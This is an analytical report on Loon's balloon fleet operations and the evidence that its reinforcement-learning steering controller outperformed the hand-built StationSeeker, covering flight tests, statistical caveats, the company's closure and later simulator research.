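On Loon's last model, the balloon and the equipment below it separated on the way down and landed under their own parachutes. In a planned landing, they separated about 3,000 m above the ground, so that air traffic controllers had only one object to follow through the altitudes where airliners fly. Without contact, they separated by default at 10,600 m, a safe choice wherever the balloon came down because it is higher than any mountain. This put two objects in the path of air traffic, though both could report their positions.

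If Loon's control system on the ground had stayed down past the time limit, all the balloons in the air, more than 90 when the fleet was at its largest, could have started to descend at about the same time. Loon spread the system across three data centers to reduce this risk. The fleet still relied on one worldwide control system, and Alexander and colleagues write that it would have needed to be divided up in the future.

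### What the flight engineers did

Candido recalls that in Loon's early days, the people steering the balloons tended to choose nearly straight routes, while the later software sometimes found better ones that zigzagged or almost turned back. As the software improved, the flight engineers' main job became dealing with problems it could not handle alone.

No engineer was responsible for a particular balloon or region. Automatic rules checked fleet data for anything unusual, such as low helium, low power or a path toward restricted airspace. The software ranked each problem by urgency and alerted the engineers on duty, and whoever accepted the alert was responsible for solving it. If there were too many problems at once, Loon could call in off-duty engineers. Decisions that affected many balloons could go up a chain of command to the operations director, since no aircraft had its own pilot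 in charge.

Loon chose this arrangement because people are poor at watching large amounts of data for rare events, and each balloon sent thousands of measurements at least once a minute. But the engineers might miss a problem that no rule detected, so Loon treated maintaining these rules as essential to safety.

Engineers could override the automation at three levels. In the border example, from highest to lowest, an engineer could change the dispatcher's settings to keep balloons farther from the border, assign AwayNoFly to the balloon, or order it to go to 6,500 Pa. Loon encouraged engineers to use the highest level that would solve the problem. A direct altitude command moved the balloon once, and someone then had to decide when to move it again. Changing the dispatcher's settings left later moves to the software and could prevent the same problem with other balloons. Loon recorded when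 and why engineers stepped in, and used these records to improve the automation.

The engineers did much of their work with other people. They coordinated flights with air traffic control in each country. X's *Take Me to Kenya* describes them working through a long list of checks with the launch crew before each flight. They also chose landing sites with recovery teams, using software that could predict hours in advance where a balloon would land if it began its descent at a given point on its path.

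### The fleet's safety record

Loon logged more than 1.9 million flight hours. Alexander and colleagues describe its safety record as exceptional, though this is the company's own judgment. Loon followed ICAO's guidelines for managing safety, which the rules did not require for balloons.

*Loon Stratospheric Sensor Data* (Rhodes and Candido, 2021) lists 2,131 flights over Loon's whole history, from August 2011 to May 2021, totalling more than 218 years (about 1.9 million hours) in the air. The fleet had already passed one million hours when the first learned controller flew over Peru in July 2019, so more than half of the record comes from flights steered by people or older software. The storm rules, AwayNoFly and the flight engineers also protected the later flights, so the record is weak evidence of how safe the learned controller would have been without them.

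Loon's 1.9 million flight hours are also too few to show that it was as safe as airlines have to be. One limit used for conventional aircraft is 1.5 fatal accidents per 100 million flight hours. Even if Loon had no fatal accidents, its flight hours could only show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below about 160 per 100 million hours. Showing that it met the limit would take about 200 million hours without a fatal accident.

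Alexander and colleagues argue that accidents per flight hour is the wrong measure for a balloon with nobody on board. The danger is to people on the ground and in aircraft below, so an hour over a city carries more risk than an hour over the open Pacific. Loon's balloons also changed course with the wind, so the company could not assess a route's safety once and reuse the result for later flights.

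## How did the learned controller compare with StationSeeker?

Loon compared the two controllers in simulation, then with one balloon each over Peru in July 2019, and then with a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days. The learned controller did better in all three comparisons. The simulation covered the widest range of conditions, but only the flights tested the improvement in real winds.

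### The simulation benchmark

The learned controller had an average TWR50 of 55.1%, compared with 40.5% for StationSeeker, according to figures that AI Business quotes from the *Nature* paper. It therefore spent about 13.2 hours a day in range, 3.5 hours more than StationSeeker.

These averages are almost certainly from simulation, though AI Business does not label them as such. Loon ran its Pacific test at a site where StationSeeker performed superbly, and an average of 40.5% would mean the balloon was out of range for about 14 hours a day. That figure makes more sense for a benchmark that includes places and dates with poor winds. The TWR50 of about 55% that later work sometimes gives as Loon's result is therefore a simulator score.

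A gain of this size could let a fleet provide similar coverage with fewer balloons. Suppose a phone company needs at least one balloon in range, and each balloon's time in range is independent of the others'. Two balloons with a TWR50 of 55.1% would provide coverage 80% of the time. With a TWR50 of 40.5%, it would take three balloons to provide 79%. Real balloons share weather, so bad winds would often carry them all away together, and both coverage figures would be lower.

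Alexander and colleagues describe a published comparison in which the learned controller beat "several other optimized steering control algorithms" besides StationSeeker. Tree search was probably one of them, since it was the only other main type of steering controller that Loon used. In the same comparison, the learned controller's time in range increased during training. If the network's inputs and the simulator stayed the same throughout, the increase must have come from what the network learned.

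In simulation, reusing a noise seed gives both controllers the same winds, so neither can do better just because it had better weather. Engineers can also simulate hundreds of flights in the time a real balloon needs for one.

The simulator still gave the learned controller an advantage, because the network had trained in it and could have learned to exploit its errors. StationSeeker's hand-written rules would be less likely to benefit from those errors.

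Choosing the best of many trained networks can also inflate a score. If Loon had trained 20 equally good networks, each with a true TWR50 of 54%, and random variation in the benchmark moved each score by about half a point, the best of the 20 would typically score 54.9%. That 0.9-point gain is far too small to explain a lead of 14.6 points, unless the benchmark was much noisier than assumed here.

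A TWR50 from one set of simulated winds is also a poor guide to the score in another, so two controllers can be meaningfully compared only if both flew in the same conditions. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* reports a 24% improvement over perciatelli44, or 1.8 hours a day, which implies that perciatelli44 spent only about 7.5 hours a day in range in that paper's tests, a TWR50 of 31%.

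### One balloon each over Peru

In the first flight test, Loon flew one balloon with cannelloni7 and a nearby one with StationSeeker. It tracked each balloon's distance from a Romer box, a ground device that recorded 4G service quality. Both balloons flew without human intervention.

Candido reports that cannelloni7 kept its balloon consistently closer to the box than StationSeeker did. Alexander and colleagues' account includes a chart of early results, probably from the same flights, in which cannelloni7 also had the better TWR50. In that chart, StationSeeker's balloon made long drifts away from its target that cannelloni7's balloon avoided.

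Candido had spent years tuning StationSeeker, and writes that he and his colleagues were nervous and "hoping to lose". The learned controller flew a much smoother path, though they had expected it to fly more roughly than one designed by hand. At one point it tacked back and forth through a very localized wind pattern. Candido and Sameera Ponda, who watched the test with him, took this as a sign that the method worked.

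One balloon was enough to test for a severe sim-to-real gap, since a single flight would have had only a 10% chance of success if the gap had made nine out of ten flights fail. The test could not rule out a less severe problem, because even a gap that made half of all flights fail would have left a 50% chance of success.

The test was also weak evidence that cannelloni7 was the better controller, because two balloons with identical controllers would drift apart too, and each would have an even chance of finishing ahead. Five wins for cannelloni7 in five tests with separate pairs of balloons would have been stronger evidence, since the chance of that result with equal controllers is about 3%.

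A longer flight with the same two balloons would have been of limited help because small differences can grow. A balloon that drifts 200 km away enters different winds and may need days to return. In a ten-day test, one three-day drift would lower a balloon's TWR50 by 30 points, whether it began with a poor decision or an unlucky gust. Candido makes a similar point about sports, where a single game can be random but the best teams stand out over a season.

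### A group of balloons over the Pacific

In the Pacific test, perciatelli44 had to keep balloons within 50 km of a point on the equator. Over 39 days, it flew them for nearly 3,000 hours in total, which works out to an average of about three balloons at a time.

One of those balloons was HBAL703, which set Loon's record of 312 days aloft. RCR Wireless News' *Loon balloon sets record* says it spent seven months over the Pacific before landing in Mexico in March 2020. The 39-day test must therefore have begun between about August 2019 and March 2020, well before Loon published the results in December 2020.

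The learned controller kept its balloons in range more of the time and used less power, according to Candido. Press accounts agree on the time in range but differ on other details. Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* describes a single balloon, but Candido clearly describes several. Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere* gives the name StationSeeker to the learned controller instead of the hand-built one that lost, so readers could easily get the result backwards.

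StationSeeker already kept balloons in range most of the time at this site, which left the learned controller little room to improve. In the simulation benchmark, the learned controller spent about a quarter less time out of range than StationSeeker. The table shows the effect the same proportional reduction would have at other sites.

| StationSeeker's TWR50 | Hours out of range per day | Gain from cutting those hours by a quarter | Extra time in range per day |
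|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5% (benchmark average) | 14.3 | 14.6 points | 3.5 hours |
| 60% | 9.6 | 4/10 of 24.5, or 9.8 points | 2.4 hours |
| 80% | 4.8 | 4.9 points | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 | 2.5 points | 0.6 hours |

A smaller gain is also harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 84.9% takes about five times as much independent data as detecting one from 40.5% to 55.1%. So a clear improvement at a site where StationSeeker already performed well is more impressive than one of the same size at a site where it performed poorly.

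Loon also did not pick a site where StationSeeker was weak. But the choice of site means the flights don't show how the two controllers would have compared in difficult winds. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary published alongside the *Nature* paper, Osprey thinks unusual winds probably made station-keeping easier during the flights.

### The tortoise and the hare

Candido compares StationSeeker to the hare and Perciatelli44 to the tortoise. StationSeeker made quick approaches and overshot the target. Perciatelli44 approached less often and more slowly, and aimed to keep the balloon inside the circle with as few maneuvers as possible.

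This can work because a slow wind across the outer part of the circle can keep a balloon in range longer than a fast wind over the station. For example, a 10 m/s wind that blows straight over the station carries a balloon across the full 100 km in 2.8 hours. A 3 m/s wind that comes no closer than 40 km to the center carries it only 60 km through the circle, but that takes 5.6 hours, twice as long.

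Fewer crossings also mean fewer changes of altitude. If the balloon must move 2,000 Pa up or down after each crossing to find a returning wind, half of those moves are descents. Each descent uses 500 Wh with the pump from the earlier battery example. The table doesn't include the time the balloon needs to change altitude.

| Path | Time in range per crossing | Crossings per day | Descents per day | Pump energy per day |
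|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the center at 10 m/s | 2.8 hours | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2,160 Wh |
| Near the edge at 3 m/s | 5.6 hours | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1,080 Wh |

A balloon flying near the edge has less time to correct for an unexpected wind. If the wind pushes it outward at 1 m/s, a balloon 45 km from its station will leave the circle in about 1.4 hours, compared with almost 14 hours for a balloon at the center. Perciatelli44 could fly near the edge only if it responded to such drifts early.

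Greaves and Castro say the learned controller stayed longer in their simulated flight because it could plan ahead. Its value estimates took into account the trip back from the center, which StationSeeker's scores left out.

### How much power did it save?

Accounts of the Pacific test differ on how much power the learned controller used. Candido reports that it used less than StationSeeker overall, and far less while passively keeping station. Cosmos reports that the two used comparable battery power, and Osprey also describes their power use as similar.

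Part of the difference may come from where the controllers used power. Candido notes that the energy perciatelli44 saved inside the circle was available for larger maneuvers once a balloon had drifted out. That would also help explain Cosmos' report that the learned controller's balloons returned to position faster.

For example, suppose the learned controller averages 15 W in range and 55 W outside, while StationSeeker averages 30 W in range and 35 W outside. If the learned controller is in range 80% of the time and StationSeeker 70%, their overall averages are 23 W and 31.5 W. The learned controller then uses 50% less power than StationSeeker in range but only 27% less overall. These figures are invented, except for the 55 W, which comes from tkukurin's notes and is for a learned controller 50 to 100 km from its station.

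By all of these accounts, perciatelli44 used no more power than StationSeeker, so it did not gain its extra time in range by pumping more.

### How much evidence is 3,000 hours?

The nearly 3,000 flight hours contain far fewer than 3,000 independent observations, because consecutive hours are correlated. A balloon that is in range at noon will probably still be in range at 1 p.m., and one that has drifted 300 km away will almost certainly still be out of range an hour later.

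Suppose, for example, that the learned controller is in range for 80% of 3,000 hours and StationSeeker for 70% of 1,000 hours, a difference of 10 percentage points. The margin of error on this difference depends on how long a balloon must fly before its situation is effectively new. For simplicity, the calculation treats each balloon as either in range or out of range for a whole block of time.

| Length of an independent block | Blocks for the learned controller | Blocks for StationSeeker | Difference, with 95% margin |
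|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10 ± 3 points |
| 12 hours | 250 | 83 | 10 ± 11 points |
| 24 hours | 125 | 42 | 10 ± 16 points |
| 48 hours | 63 | 21 | 10 ± 22 points |

If every hour were independent, luck would be very unlikely to explain the difference. When the hours are grouped into blocks of 12 or more, the margin of error includes zero, so luck could explain it. A statistical test that counts each hour separately can therefore give a very small p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large between equally good controllers) even when the evidence is modest.

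In a footnote, Candido identifies HBAL703's path as number 16 among the learned controller's flight paths in the appendix to the *Nature* paper, so there were at least 16. If they all came from the Pacific test, the average path lasted less than eight days. Sixteen or more paths make a far better sample than the single path from Peru, but a much smaller one than one might assume from the 3,000 hours.

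The table is too pessimistic in one respect. Balloons near the same station at the same time face much the same weather whichever controller they use, so a bad week lowers both scores. Comparing the balloons day by day removes much of this shared variation, which is the main advantage of flying the controllers together instead of comparing perciatelli44 with StationSeeker's results from an earlier season.

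The uncertainty also depends on how the hours are split between the two controllers. In the example, most of it comes from having only 1,000 hours under StationSeeker. Tripling the learned controller's hours to 9,000 would narrow the margin by only 7%, while splitting the original 4,000 hours equally would narrow it by 16%. An unequal split does not in itself favor either controller, but a reader who looks only at the total hours may think the comparison is more precise than it is.

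One way to deal with related hours is to resample whole flights, so that a three-day drift isn't counted as 72 separate failures. An analyst draws flights at random from each group, with some appearing more than once and others left out, and calculates the difference in TWR50. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on a few good or bad flights.

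### Were the two sides treated equally?

The comparison also depends on which balloons each controller flew. Balloons differed in age, pump wear and usable altitude range, and any of these could affect time in range. HBAL703, for instance, had been flying for at least three months before it could have joined the test. Its age might have hurt its performance, but its long life also suggests that it was unusually sound.

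Random assignment prevents anyone from giving the better balloons to a favored controller, but with so few balloons it cannot ensure that the groups are equal. With four balloons at the station, three under the learned controller and one under StationSeeker, there are only four possible assignments. If the two controllers were equally good, StationSeeker's balloon would still have a one-in-four chance of doing worst. Redrawing the assignment each week for five weeks would give 1,024 possible sequences.

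Loon could easily switch a balloon to a different controller in flight, so it could have compared both controllers on each balloon. But the second controller would start wherever the first left the balloon. If a balloon was 300 km from its station when perciatelli44 replaced StationSeeker, perciatelli44's record would begin with many hours out of range that it did not cause. An analyst could exclude the first day after each switch, but would lose some data.

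Balloons near the same station also shared wind measurements, so they could have helped one another. If StationSeeker moved up and down more often, it would have measured more altitudes, and perciatelli44's balloons could have drawn on those measurements without using power to collect them. StationSeeker's balloon would have benefited from measurements by about three others. Either controller might therefore have performed differently alone, but the sharing made the test a more realistic guide to how a fleet would perform.

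The safety layer is another possible difference between the controllers, since the Pacific results reflect both the learned network and the safety layer's overrides. If the same rules applied to StationSeeker, they would probably have blocked more of its commands, because frequent descents make a controller more likely to run short of power at night. Counting that effect would be fair, since it is a real drawback of descending often, unless one controller had stricter limits than the other. The public simulator applies the same limits to both.

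### Did the score favor the learned controller?

Loon trained perciatelli44 to stay within 50 km of the station and then compared the controllers by how long they did so. StationSeeker seems to have given more weight to reaching the center, so some of perciatelli44's lead may have come from having a goal that matched the score more closely.

Comparing perciatelli44 with the later, region-based version of Seeker would better separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of a better-chosen target.

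A controller with a higher TWR50 could also provide less phone service at the station, because a Loon balloon counted as in range up to 50 km away but could only serve phones up to 30 km away. For example, a controller that spends 75% of its time within 50 km of the station, all of it within 30 km, would provide service there 75% of the time. One that spends 85% of its time within 50 km, but only half of that within 30 km, would provide service 42.5% of the time.

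Two results suggest that the learned approach did not depend on this weakness in the score. In Peru, cannelloni7's balloon was closer to the Romer box throughout the test, so it also did better when Loon measured distance directly. Loon later built and flew prototypes of learned controllers that aimed for tighter positions. To keep the balloon nearer the center, engineers could change the reward and train a new network, though the balloon might then have had to pump more.

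### Can outsiders check the result?

Loon and Google built the learned controller, ran the tests and wrote the paper. They stood to benefit from a result they could present as the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system. But they also had a practical reason to compare the controllers accurately, since Loon intended to use the winner in its own fleet. Candido had a personal stake in both controllers because he had helped build StationSeeker and its replacement.

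Osprey, an atmospheric scientist at Oxford who was not one of the paper's authors, called the work a big advance in applying reinforcement learning to real problems. His judgment rests on the data Loon reported.

Outsiders can check the simulated comparison more directly, because Google released both perciatelli44 and StationSeeker with the Balloon Learning Environment. Anyone can fly them in the same simulated winds, measure how long each stays in range of the station, and change the distance that counts as in range. This can show whether perciatelli44 has an advantage in a simulator that Loon did not use for its original benchmark, but the two simulators share many assumptions.

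Loon also published its flight data after it closed. A researcher with the balloons' positions and a record of which controller was flying each one could recalculate the Pacific scores, test other distances and resample whole flights.

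## What happened when the learned controller went into routine service?

Loon moved the learned controller into routine service after the Pacific test. By December 2020 it was handling what Candido calls the navigation system's most complex task. He writes that moving from a single trial to everyday use normally takes a huge amount of work, but that this transition was quick and smooth, with improvements "on almost every axis". He does not name the axes or give figures.

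Loon does not appear to have published the date of the change either. The Pacific test ended in September 2019 at the earliest, and Loon's flight records stop in May 2021. Routine use therefore lasted less than two years, and perhaps only several months.

A quick switch to the learned controller is plausible because Loon designed it as a drop-in replacement for StationSeeker, so the balloons needed no new software.

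### Which figures would support the claim?

The closest published figure to a routine-service result comes from the Pacific test, where balloons stayed within 50 km of their station 79% of the time. *KEBBABS* (2026), a proposal to search for hypothetical particles called axions using pairs of balloons, reports the figure. The 79% is presumably the learned controller's score, but the site had favorable winds, so it is weak evidence of performance in routine service elsewhere.

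In its commercial work, Loon tracked a suitable measure called navigation availability, which Alexander and colleagues define as the time balloons spent in a service region divided by the time Loon wanted them there. Multiplying this by network availability, the share of the desired time in which the phone network worked, gave the availability of the whole service.

During tests in Peru, network availability rose from 6% in November 2018 to a peak of 77% in September 2019. That gain came from work on radios and network software; the learned controller had at most just finished its flight tests by then. Navigation had become the main limit on service. For example, if balloons were in the region 50% of the time and the network worked 77% of that time, service would be available 38.5% of the time. Adding ten percentage points to network availability would raise that to 43.5%, while adding ten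 points to the time balloons spent in the region would raise it to 46.2%.

Alexander and colleagues chart navigation availability in Kenya, but they describe only the service regions and do not mention which controllers were flying. Even a clear rise in availability after the switch to the learned controller would have been hard to interpret, because the winds varied by season and Loon was updating its other software every week.

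Loon also came to count time in a region only when a balloon could reach a ground station, directly or through another balloon. A balloon that stayed close to its target location without such a link could not serve phone users, so a controller could improve TWR50 without improving the service by the same amount.

### Beyond station-keeping

In routine service, the learned controllers avoided storms and closed airspace as well as keeping station. Loon tested them for several other jobs in flight, but only as prototypes:

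- **Following route maps.** The controller had to follow one of Cartographer's long-distance routes.
- **Using a propeller.** This added a choice of sideways direction and speed to the choice of altitude, and the propeller drew on the same limited power as the pump.
- **Meeting tighter targets.** Some prototypes aimed to stay closer to a point, and others to visit one periodically.
- **Controlling several balloons together.** Balloons steered separately could end up in a clump, where Loon switched off some of their phone equipment because it was not needed.

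Alexander and colleagues give no results for these prototypes, so it isn't clear how close any of them were to regular use.

The lack of a production controller for route maps matters because balloons spent much of their time traveling. When commercial service began, the trip from Loon's launch sites to Kenya often took more than a month. A balloon blown away from South America sometimes had to circle the globe to return, which took 20 to 30 days. Seeker or tree search presumably flew most of these journeys. If a balloon spent four days at its station and 30 days getting back, the learned controller would have flown it for about 12% of the cycle.

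Loon left tree search running in production while its developers concentrated on the learned controllers. Loon expected every later steering controller to be learned, using Sleepwalk or something similar.

### Updating a fleet in flight

Loon updated software most often where a mistake was easiest to reverse.

| Where the software ran | How often Loon updated it |
|---|---|
| Loon's data centers, including steering controllers | Whenever needed, and at least weekly |
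| Phone companies' data centers | Weekly, as a target |
| Communications equipment on the balloons | Weekly as a target, but every four to six weeks in practice |
| Flight electronics on the balloons | Never after launch |

Engineers could quickly reverse a faulty update in a data center, although it could affect the whole fleet. A faulty update to a balloon's equipment might be impossible to undo, but it affected only that balloon. Engineers reviewed known bugs and, despite the ban on updating the flight electronics, could have sent a fix to a flying balloon if the risk had been high enough.

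Loon preferred many small releases to a few large ones, because engineers can more easily find the change that caused a problem when a release contains only a few. Another engineer reviewed every change, and automated tests checked it. Loon also tested releases on real balloon hardware, including at temperatures below −60 °C, and this testing was the main bottleneck.

Loon then ran a staged trial on balloons already in the air. Engineers updated one representative balloon, usually watched it for about a day, and then updated progressively larger groups. Sometimes the first balloon drifted out of the service area and lost its fast connection, so they had to choose another and start again.

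Despite these precautions, updates permanently disabled the communications equipment on two of the hundreds of balloons flown. The flight electronics were separate, so Loon could still control both balloons, and they landed normally. Alexander and colleagues were more worried about settings that engineers could change between releases without a proper staged trial. They call these changes "a ticking time bomb", though the failure they feared never happened.

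### Replacing or withdrawing a neural network

Because the network ran on the ground, Loon could replace or withdraw it without updating any balloons. A dispatcher or flight engineer could withdraw a network by assigning StationSeeker or tree search to the balloons it controlled. The new controller's first commands would normally arrive by satellite within minutes.

The same arrangement would have let Loon try a new network on one balloon before giving it to the rest. Alexander and colleagues don't say whether Loon did this.

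A one-day trial could reveal a network that crashed or sent absurd commands, but not one that steered slightly worse. If a new network lowered TWR50 from 79% to 69%, a balloon would spend an average of 7.4 hours a day out of range instead of 5, and one unlucky drift could easily produce that difference. If each balloon-day counts as one independent result, either in range or out, Loon would need about 300 balloon-days with each network to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That would take a month with ten balloons on each network. Loon would have had to rely mostly on simulation to evaluate small changes in performance, despite the sim-to-real gap.

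Loon's engineers could fix a bad rule in StationSeeker and include the change in the next weekly release. Fixing a neural network took longer, because it has no single line to correct and training a new one took weeks. In the meantime, Loon could go back to an earlier network or add a rule outside the network to block the bad behavior.

Finding the cause could also be difficult. Loon's engineers had trouble understanding why Minkowski, the program that arranged radio links between balloons, selected one arrangement over another, even though it did not use machine learning.

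Engineers who keep an older controller as a fallback must maintain it and adapt it to each new type of balloon. Loon's plan to use only learned controllers would have saved that work. But a new type of balloon might then have had only another neural network to fall back on, possibly one trained in the same simulator and with the same faults.

### Why Loon closed

Alphabet announced in January 2021 that it would close Loon. Teller, who ran X, the Alphabet research division where Loon began, wrote in *Loons Final Flight* (2021) that the reason was that the road to commercial viability had proved much longer and riskier than hoped. He listed precise navigation among the company's achievements. Loon's chief executive, Alastair Westgarth, said the company had not found a way to get costs low enough for a lasting business (Via Satellite, *Alphabet Shutters Loon Venture*, 2021).

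Steering was still part of Loon's cost problem. Each balloon spent only a small fraction of its life serving customers, and its equipment limited its revenue during that time. Better station-keeping helped but did not shorten the long return trips.

According to Alexander and colleagues, a propeller that added 3 m/s of sideways speed would have cut the average time to return to Kenya from 30 days to six. The table compares this with a better controller that extends each stay from four days to five. The stay lengths are invented, and the last column assumes perfectly spaced balloons.

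| Change | Days in the service area | Days to return | Share of time in the area | Balloons needed for constant coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 30 | 12% | 8.5 |
| Better controller | 5 | 30 | 14% | 7 |
| Propeller | 4 | 6 | 40% | 2.5 |

Loon's later balloons had propellers, but their round shape created too much drag for them to reach 3 m/s. The company was therefore designing Hammerhead, a 60-meter airship that would have combined propulsion with steering by altitude. Loon estimated internally that each airship would cost five to ten times as much as a balloon and earn perhaps 10 to 50 times as much revenue over its lifetime. Loon closed before it could test those estimates in service.

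### Where the technology and staff went

In September 2021, Loon (2021) released sensor data from every balloon flight, including temperature, pressure and wind readings taken every 60 seconds. It published the *Loon Library* in the same collection. It also promised not to enforce 270 patents and patent applications on subjects including navigation and fleet management.

Loon transferred other patents to SoftBank, whose subsidiary HAPSMobile was developing a solar-powered aircraft, and to Raven, whose Aerostar business had made balloons for Loon. The optical links Loon had developed to connect its balloons became the basis of Taara, an X project that provides internet connections on the ground. Loon does not list the Sleepwalk training system or the networks used in routine service among the things it released or transferred, although Google later published perciatelli44 with its open simulator.

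Teller wrote that most of the staff would leave over the following months and that he hoped many would find other jobs at X, Google or Alphabet. A small group stayed to end the Kenyan service and wind down operations safely. Teller was describing plans at the time of the closure, so his statement doesn't show where people eventually went.

Researchers still use the flight data. *KEBBABS* analyzes pairs of Loon balloons that flew between October and December 2019. Paired balloons were about 27 km apart on average, and their separation typically varied by 11.5 km around its three-day average. The proposal uses these figures to support its assumption that two scientific balloons could stay roughly 30 km apart, even though Loon was not trying to control the distance between its balloons.

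Evidence that anyone else has put learned balloon control into operation is much weaker. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *About RL HAB*, the documentation for a balloon simulator, states that both Loon and Aerostar have demonstrated horizontal control with deep reinforcement learning. It gives no source, flight date or result for Aerostar. The sentence may conflate two facts, that both companies steered balloons by changing altitude and that Loon used reinforcement learning to do it. Aerostar's work on Loon's balloons and Raven's share of the patents make the claim plausible but don't confirm that Aerostar flew a learned controller.

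## Does the result hold in other winds and against other methods?

Loon's best flight evidence for the learned controller comes from 39 days over the equatorial Pacific, where the winds suited steering by altitude. Osprey warns that such conditions last only months at a time, even at the equator, and that the controller might struggle to match its success elsewhere. Other researchers have since mapped where balloons can hold a position. They have also trained new controllers in Google's public simulator, the Balloon Learning Environment (BLE), and built a planner that beats perciatelli44 there.

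### Equatorial winds that reverse

In the stratosphere above the equator, layers of eastward and westward wind alternate with height and slowly sink. Each layer is strongest near 30 km and disappears near 15 km, and a layer blowing the opposite way follows it down. The wind at a given altitude therefore reverses about every 14 months. Meteorologists call this pattern the quasi-biennial oscillation because a full cycle takes a little over two years.

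Loon's balloons flew between about 16 and 20 km. When the boundary between two wind layers lies in that range, a balloon can drift away from its station on one wind and return on the other. But if a single layer fills the range, the wind carries the balloon the same way at every altitude it can reach. The boundaries typically sink by about 1 km a month, so each would take about four months to cross Loon's range, and the next would arrive about ten months later. This explains why good conditions come and go over months, although shorter-lived winds complicate the pattern.

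The Pacific test lasted less than a month and a half, so it can't show how large the learned controller's lead would have been in a month when a single wind layer filled the balloons' altitude range. Osprey thinks unusual winds made the flights easier. These winds were large disturbances that had reached the tropical stratosphere from high latitudes.

Bellemare and colleagues describe their controller as robust to the natural diversity of stratospheric winds. They support this mainly with the simulation benchmark. The flight evidence is narrower because Peru, Kenya and the Pacific site are all in the tropics. Osprey acknowledges that a skillful controller could also exploit smaller and faster wind variations, which occur in many places. Cannelloni7 may have done this over Peru.

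### Where steering by altitude can work

A balloon may drift away because its controller chose badly or because no reachable wind would have brought it back. *Seasonal and geographic viability of high altitude balloon navigation* (Brown, Linz and Leidich, 2024) examines the second cause. The study simulated balloons in ERA5 winds and used tree search to find the altitude changes that kept each balloon within 50 km of its target for as long as possible. The simulations covered thousands of flights around the world over five years, according to *High-altitude balloons*, an ECMWF newsletter article about the study.

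Balloons did best at low latitudes and poorly in the midlatitudes, where strong winds tend to blow in the same direction at every altitude. Summer was usually better than winter in both hemispheres, and in summer the favorable conditions near the equator spread into the wider tropics and subtropics.

The search appears to have planned with the same winds that then moved the balloon, so it had no forecast errors. Its results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a working controller would achieve, though the limit is approximate because ERA5 leaves out some of the small waves that a real balloon could use. Still, where even this search failed, a better-trained network would probably not have helped much. ECMWF concludes that operators in such regions would need coordinated groups of balloons, which is how Loon covered Kenya when the winds there all blew one way.

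How well a balloon can navigate also depends on the range of altitudes it can reach. *The stratospheric Goldilocks zone is critical for high-altitude balloon navigation*, a post about research at the balloon maker Urban Sky, describes a comparison of 338 altitude ranges using 250 million wind profiles from five years of weather data. The researchers found the most useful mix of winds in ranges that start below 16 km and extend above 21 km. Loon's usual ceiling was about 1 km below that upper limit, so a balloon that could fly higher might have found a returning wind that Loon's balloons could not reach under any controller.

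To score a range, the researchers drew each wind as a point on a circle according to its direction, joined the points into a polygon and measured its area. Three evenly spaced directions fill 41% of the circle, four fill 64% and eight fill 90%. The score is quick to calculate, but it is only a rough guide to station-keeping:

- It ignores wind speed, so a range full of fast winds can score as well as one full of slow winds.
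- Two exactly opposite winds score zero because a line has no area, yet a balloon could shuttle between them all day.
- Winds toward the north, northeast and east score about 7%, although a balloon that used only those winds could never return.

Urban Sky also has a commercial interest in the finding. The post argues that regulators could severely impair this kind of navigation by limiting balloons to altitudes below 18 km.

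### A simulator anyone can use

The Balloon Learning Environment (BLE) lets researchers outside Loon test controllers without flying real balloons. It models the balloon's pump, valve, solar power, battery, temperature and superpressure, and updates them every ten seconds of simulated time.

The simulated balloon moves sideways at exactly the speed of the wind, and its vertical speed adjusts instantly to the forces on it. These simplifications probably matter little for a vehicle that takes hours to change altitude. Replacing historical winds with generated ones could matter more. Greaves and Castro generated the winds with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress examples into a few numbers and can then turn new sets of numbers into similar examples. It can produce endless plausible winds, but it may smooth out or miss rare patterns. Google also released the historical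 winds used to train it, so researchers could build their own generators.

In the standard test, each trial lasts two days and begins at a random place within 10° of the equator, on a random date from 2011 to 2014. The balloon can fly at altitudes between 15.4 and 19.1 km. A high score is therefore no evidence of how well a controller would perform in midlatitude winds, and little evidence of how it would manage a balloon over several months.

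Perciatelli44 had a TWR50 of 31.8% over 10,000 such trials. That is far below the 79% reported from the Pacific, but the test includes many trials in which no controller could have done well. Greaves and Castro report that learned controllers can outperform expert-designed ones in the BLE, as in Loon's comparisons.

Other researchers have adapted the simulator to different balloons. Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for cheap latex balloons, which rise by dropping sand and descend by releasing helium. The balloon can't replace either in the air, so every maneuver shortens the flight. Their controller kept the balloon within 50 km of its target for an average of 25% of a three-day flight.

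Saunders and colleagues call this consistent with the state of the art, but the comparison is rough because their balloon could reach different altitudes from Loon's and they used winds from one tropical location over three months. Their result supports the claim that reinforcement learning can control a different kind of balloon more strongly than the claim that it does so as well as perciatelli44.

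### Training new controllers from old ones

The BLE also let other researchers test how easily they could match perciatelli44. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch, and none performed as well as perciatelli44. The one most like it, with the same type of network and learning method, did particularly poorly.

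The likely reason is the amount of training. Perciatelli44 trained for 40 days on many computers in Loon's simulator. Each of the new networks trained for 10 to 12 hours on a single cloud machine with specialized chips, over 50,000 simulated flights. If those were standard two-day flights, they add up to 2.4 million hours, compared with the tens of millions that Candido reports for Loon's controllers. Perciatelli44 had also trained on a wider region than the BLE covers. Loon's learning method was public, but using it with modest computing power was not enough to reproduce Loon's result.

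Agarwal and colleagues then used perciatelli44 as a teacher. They wanted a new network to start from the old one's skill without having to copy its design or its mistakes forever. Their method, QDagger, adds an imitation term to ordinary Q-learning:

total error = Q-learning error + λ · disagreement with the teacher

The student first learns from recordings of the teacher's decisions. It then flies simulated balloons itself and is given the action the teacher would have taken in each situation it reaches. This second stage matters because the student's mistakes lead to situations that a good teacher rarely meets, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. During training, λ (lambda) shrinks to zero, which allows the student to choose a different action from the teacher's when that action earns more reward.

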